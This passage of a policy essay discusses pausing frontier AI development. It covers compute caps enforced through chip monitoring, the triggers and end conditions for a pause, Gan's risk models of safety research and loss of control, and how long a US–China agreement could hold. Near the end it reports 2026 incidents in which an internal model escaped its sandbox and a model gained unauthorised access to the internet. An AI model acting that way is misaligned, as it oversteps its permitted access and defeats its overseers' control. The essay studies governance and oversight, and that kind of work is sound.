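A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the cap by controlling chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. It would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow groups larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore evade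 the approval rule easily, but not the ban. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because devices that report remotely on what a chip is doing are at an early stage of development.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system. Whoever controls the chips would report their use to a national agency and to a new international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The international agency would agree on limits with its member countries, and the countries would make those limits legally binding. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve.

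Limits would have to fall over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. According to the MIRI proposal, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could train a model with 10²² operations that matches one requiring 10²⁴ today, and would not need permission. Some inventions save years at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required to about a seventh. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

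A cap therefore needs its own correction loop. Somebody has to measure what developers can achieve below the limit, notice when the limit has become too high, and lower it in time.

A compute cap would both help and hinder the correction of AI systems. People would keep using existing models and finding their faults, and the benefits agency could keep its assistant long enough to act on every audit. But repairing a model often means training it further. Under the MIRI proposal, inspectors would verify that monitored training runs use only approved methods, so someone who invented a better way to repair a fault might have to wait for permission to use it. Anyone who supports a cap to help correction should also want a fast way to get repairs approved.

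Monitoring researchers could also discourage the open criticism that helps people find faults. In its proposal, MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, and suggests narrow legal authority, control by several countries and transparency as safeguards. It argues that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. That argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

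### What starts a pause

A pause needs a trigger that people can recognise. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists four ways of pacing a leading developer, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares them.

| Rule | Example | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the strongest models | All computing serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
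| Reserve computing for other purposes | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the developer uses its computing |
| Delay the use of new models in AI research | Nine months | Which models the researchers use |
| Limit the danger | A 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Only the limit on danger is fully conditional. A company has to slow down or stop when assessors put the risk above 1 per cent, and it may speed up again when the risk falls. This rule addresses the risk people are worried about, but nobody can reliably measure it. Checking which model a researcher uses is much easier, but it doesn't show whether the danger has fallen. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is a much shorter version of the nine-month delay.

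Events can also trigger a pause, as in Buterin's proposal to halt AI temporarily after a pandemic or signs of lost control. Events are easier to recognise than a change in risk, but by the time one happens, some of the harm has been done.

### A pause until alignment is solved

Großmann quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". On the process view, alignment is never finally solved, so this demand amounts to a permanent ban. That is much harder to justify than a pause, because every later generation would lose the benefits of AI too. Someone who holds the process view and wants a pause has to specify a condition for ending it that can be met.

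One option is to end the pause when the world can meet the rate condition at the pace people expect after the restart, not just at the pace during the pause. Suppose the benefits agency stops upgrading and extending its assistant, so that new wrongful refusals stay at 1 unit a month. With k at 0.5, the backlog stays at 2 units, below the limit of 5. But if restarting would raise new refusals to 3 units a month, the backlog would climb towards 6. The agency should therefore restart only when k reaches 0.6, which means cutting the average wait from two months to about 50 days.

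If new refusals kept growing after the restart, the agency might have to stop again. The process view therefore fits recurring pauses better than a single pause that lasts until the work is done.

Another option is periodic renewal, in which a pause lapses after a set period, such as six months, unless a named body extends it. The body would then have to review the evidence regularly, even if nobody can measure k well. But without a standard for deciding, it may extend the pause out of habit or let it lapse under pressure from developers. The two options work better together, with reviews on fixed dates and the rate condition as the standard.

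MIRI would probably answer that its demand doesn't depend on the word "solved". On its website, MIRI asks for a moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". Its draft agreement suggests several conditions for ending the halt:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
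- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with caution.

Nothing on this list requires alignment to be finished, and a monitored project would continue oversight after the halt. Someone who holds the process view could accept most of them as evidence that people had become good at correcting AI.

The remaining disagreement would be about what the evidence can show. MIRI would probably say that a good record of correcting benefit assistants is weak evidence that people could correct a superintelligence, because its first serious failure might leave no chance for correction. It could also point out that ending a halt too early may be an irreversible mistake, while ending it too late means losing some years of benefits. The draft agreement argues that since nobody knows how hard alignment is, the world should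 prepare for a long halt, which leaders could later shorten.

This is a good reason to make a long halt possible, but it doesn't settle when to end one. If a halt lasts "as long as necessary", two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to end it. The draft also allows leaders to add conditions about unemployment, misuse or the concentration of power. Preventing misuse is as endless as alignment, so the original problem will return unless leaders state how much prevention is enough.

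### What time buys

A pause is only as useful as what people do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, distinguishes two dangers. Running a model is dangerous every month, because the model gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Advancing to a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. That danger depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. In the model,

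monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of each step × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both dangers for the current model and every later one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that advancing from one level of capability to another adds 0.1 to the total danger, and that running the models adds 0.01 a month. If the total danger is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If developers advance in ten months, the total is 0.2 and the probability is 18 per cent. If they take twenty months and learn nothing, the total rises to 0.3 and the probability to 26 per cent, because they run dangerous models for longer. If the slower pace lets them learn enough to halve both sources of danger throughout, the total is 0.15 and the probability is 14 per cent.

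The paper applies this to a scenario that starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Developers can delay by about a year before a rival catches up.

In the policy that the paper examines most closely, a developer uses all its computing for safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so the developer has four times as much as before, and capability research that would have taken half of its computing now takes an eighth. It uses the rest for safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose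 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two.

The 8 per cent figure is the risk if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as the paper's main assumption. If research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2 per cent. A developer that could rely on the main assumption could reduce the loss to customers by choosing a plan with seven and a half months of safety research and some service to customers afterwards. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services, and the risk would be about 8 per cent.

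A monthly limit on danger gives much less protection if developers go right up to it. The scenario's limit is just under 5 per cent a month for three leading companies together. Thirty months at that limit would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8 per cent policy does better because it stays far below the limit most of the time.

These numbers are forecasters' judgements, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, whereas surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the danger. The productivity of safety research is even less certain. The paper bases it on the assumption that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a figure adapted from the same forecasters' estimate for a system of risk limits. The model therefore can't provide evidence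 that pausing works, but it can calculate what developers should do if a year of safety research reduces the risk by about that much.

The results also depend on whether safety knowledge lasts. In the main scenario, everything learned from the first model applies fully to the last. If half of it is useless by then, this policy stays within the limit only if research is more productive than in the main scenario.

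If knowledge fades and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, a one-year pause works best when it starts about nine months into the scenario. The risk is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. This supports Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause. However, the gain from waiting is small, and waiting too long is worse than starting too early.

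### Catching up afterwards

A developer keeps receiving chips during a pause, and the computing power that builds up, called an overhang, lets it advance quickly afterwards. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer that pauses for a year and then resumes its usual practices can advance from any given level of capability twice as fast as it would have without the pause.

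In the model, catching up can reduce risk. Even if researchers learn nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the developer waits with a fairly harmless AI system and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the system the developer keeps running is already dangerous.

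This benefit disappears if hurried steps are much riskier than slow ones. The model assumes that advancing twice as fast doubles the danger each month, so the danger per step stays the same. If developers test less carefully when they hurry, the danger per step would rise. The AI Futures Project worries that unused computing power could lead to a very rapid advance once an international agreement ends.

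In this model, an overhang is worse for institutions than for the developer. If new misfit increases in line with capability growth, it would arrive twice as fast after the pause. Courts, auditors and regulators would have to double their speed during the year just to keep the eventual backlog at its old level. A pause meant to help them therefore needs a rule for what happens afterwards. For instance, developers could accept a limit on the share of computing they use for capability research, such as the one-eighth share in the plan, or governments could raise a compute cap in small steps.

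### How long a pause holds against a rival

A country that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. MIRI's proposal estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a longer period, based on forecasters' judgements that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up. In its model, catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less and less to copy once the leader stops. The model calculates that the two figures are consistent if the follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying the leader.

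While both countries comply with a pause, neither gains on the other. But their computing power keeps growing, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can advance.

| Months since both countries paused | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. As the time shrinks, monitoring has to intensify, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

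Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only 14.8 months. If both countries commit to the same safety research and each can verify the other's, it lasts 25.5 months, because cooperating is safer and so more attractive.

An agreement is harder for closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the main example, so the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring or another way to lengthen the warning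 time.

Capping the number of chips could make a pause last longer, although caps and pauses are often presented as alternatives. The warning time shrinks only because chips accumulate. If computing doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

The exact dates deserve little confidence, because Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and for how much each country values winning. The main example also assumes that governments see a race as less dangerous than the forecasters do. If a race carries the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe found in the rest of the model, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, even if the other country cheated, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The agreement could then hold only from about month 6 to month 10, after safety research has made the threat believable.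 In the model, both countries could still end up racing even when an agreement would leave them both better off.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says competition between companies and countries makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

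Comments on the statement differ. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, writes that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the companies train their models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support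 because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction by admitting outside assessors and considering a joint pause with its rivals. Governments' part in the second and third steps is much harder. The June export controls showed that the US government could interrupt access to a model, but not that it could agree with China on a common pace. MIRI judged in a 2025 draft that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

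Some of the pauses that took place in 2026 began with an incident and ended after a repair, including the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and OpenAI's suspension of the internal model that had escaped its sandbox. It is less clear what ended the pause in training and evaluation that OpenAI began in September, after a model gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that doesn't show when training resumed.

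Other pauses followed the calendar, like Anthropic's delay of pretraining until January and its 14-day waits.

If alignment needs ongoing correction, both patterns have the same weakness: the pause can end whether or not courts, regulators or customers can correct faults at the pace of development that follows. An incident pause can end when one fault is repaired, even if others are accumulating elsewhere, and a calendar pause can end before anybody has learned anything.

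### Whether developers can set the pace alone

Whether a developer's private decision to wait is as good as a law depends on which version of the process view someone holds. On the instrumental claim, it is as good if it improves the fit between AI and the public to the same degree. But the developer decides when the trigger has occurred, bears most of the loss from stopping, and worries about rivals who continue. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, writes in a comment that no actor is willing to stop alone.

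The epistemic claim requires evidence that people can rely on. Embedded evaluators could supply some of it, provided they see enough and are allowed to publish what they find. The public would then have better reason to believe that a pause had happened and that the developer had used it well.

Letting developers alone set the pace fits worst with the constitutive claim. A company is an institution that can correct its own models, but if alignment consists in correction on behalf of everyone the system affects, those people need some part in the process. When developers alone decide, someone whose benefits stopped because of a faulty assistant has no say in when its supplier resumes training. Amodei seems to accept some of this. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would give society more time for public deliberation.

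The time has to be long enough for those other institutions to use, and a delay that seems long inside an AI company may be too short to make a difference to an auditor. Suppose the agency's supplier delayed every new model by six weeks, so that models arrived every three and a half months instead of every two. Audits would still take six months, so the agency would still have replaced each model before it received the first findings about it.

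Developers usually hear about a fault before governments do, and can stop a training run on the day they find it, while a regulator might need months to order the same thing. It would therefore make sense to let a developer start a pause on its own but require an outside body to agree before the pause ends. The developer could then limit the immediate danger quickly, but could not decide by itself that the problem was solved.

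### If rivals will not slow

When rivals refuse to slow down, the argument for slowing is weaker but still holds some force, because a slowdown at home may do less to narrow the gap between the pace of change and the pace of correction. In Gan's model, the risk of global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. If only the leader pauses for a year and does safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent if both pause for a year.

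That result relies on the model's generous assumption that the first country to complete its development ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own development, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79 per cent risk, mostly because the follower does less safety research.

How a country slows down also affects the risk. With a rival racing, a monthly limit on danger raises the global risk in the model from 80 to 97 per cent, and a delay on using new AI models for research raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in the scenario, when AI models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. People who expect rivals to continue have a reason to prefer an early pause within the available lead to a slowdown near the end. They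 also have a reason to protect research from theft, since halving how fast the follower can copy gives the leader about three more months.

Nobody has to adopt AI as fast as developers compete to build it. A country that can't slow the growth of AI capabilities can still decide how quickly its public offices come to rely on AI, and can spend more on the people who check its output.
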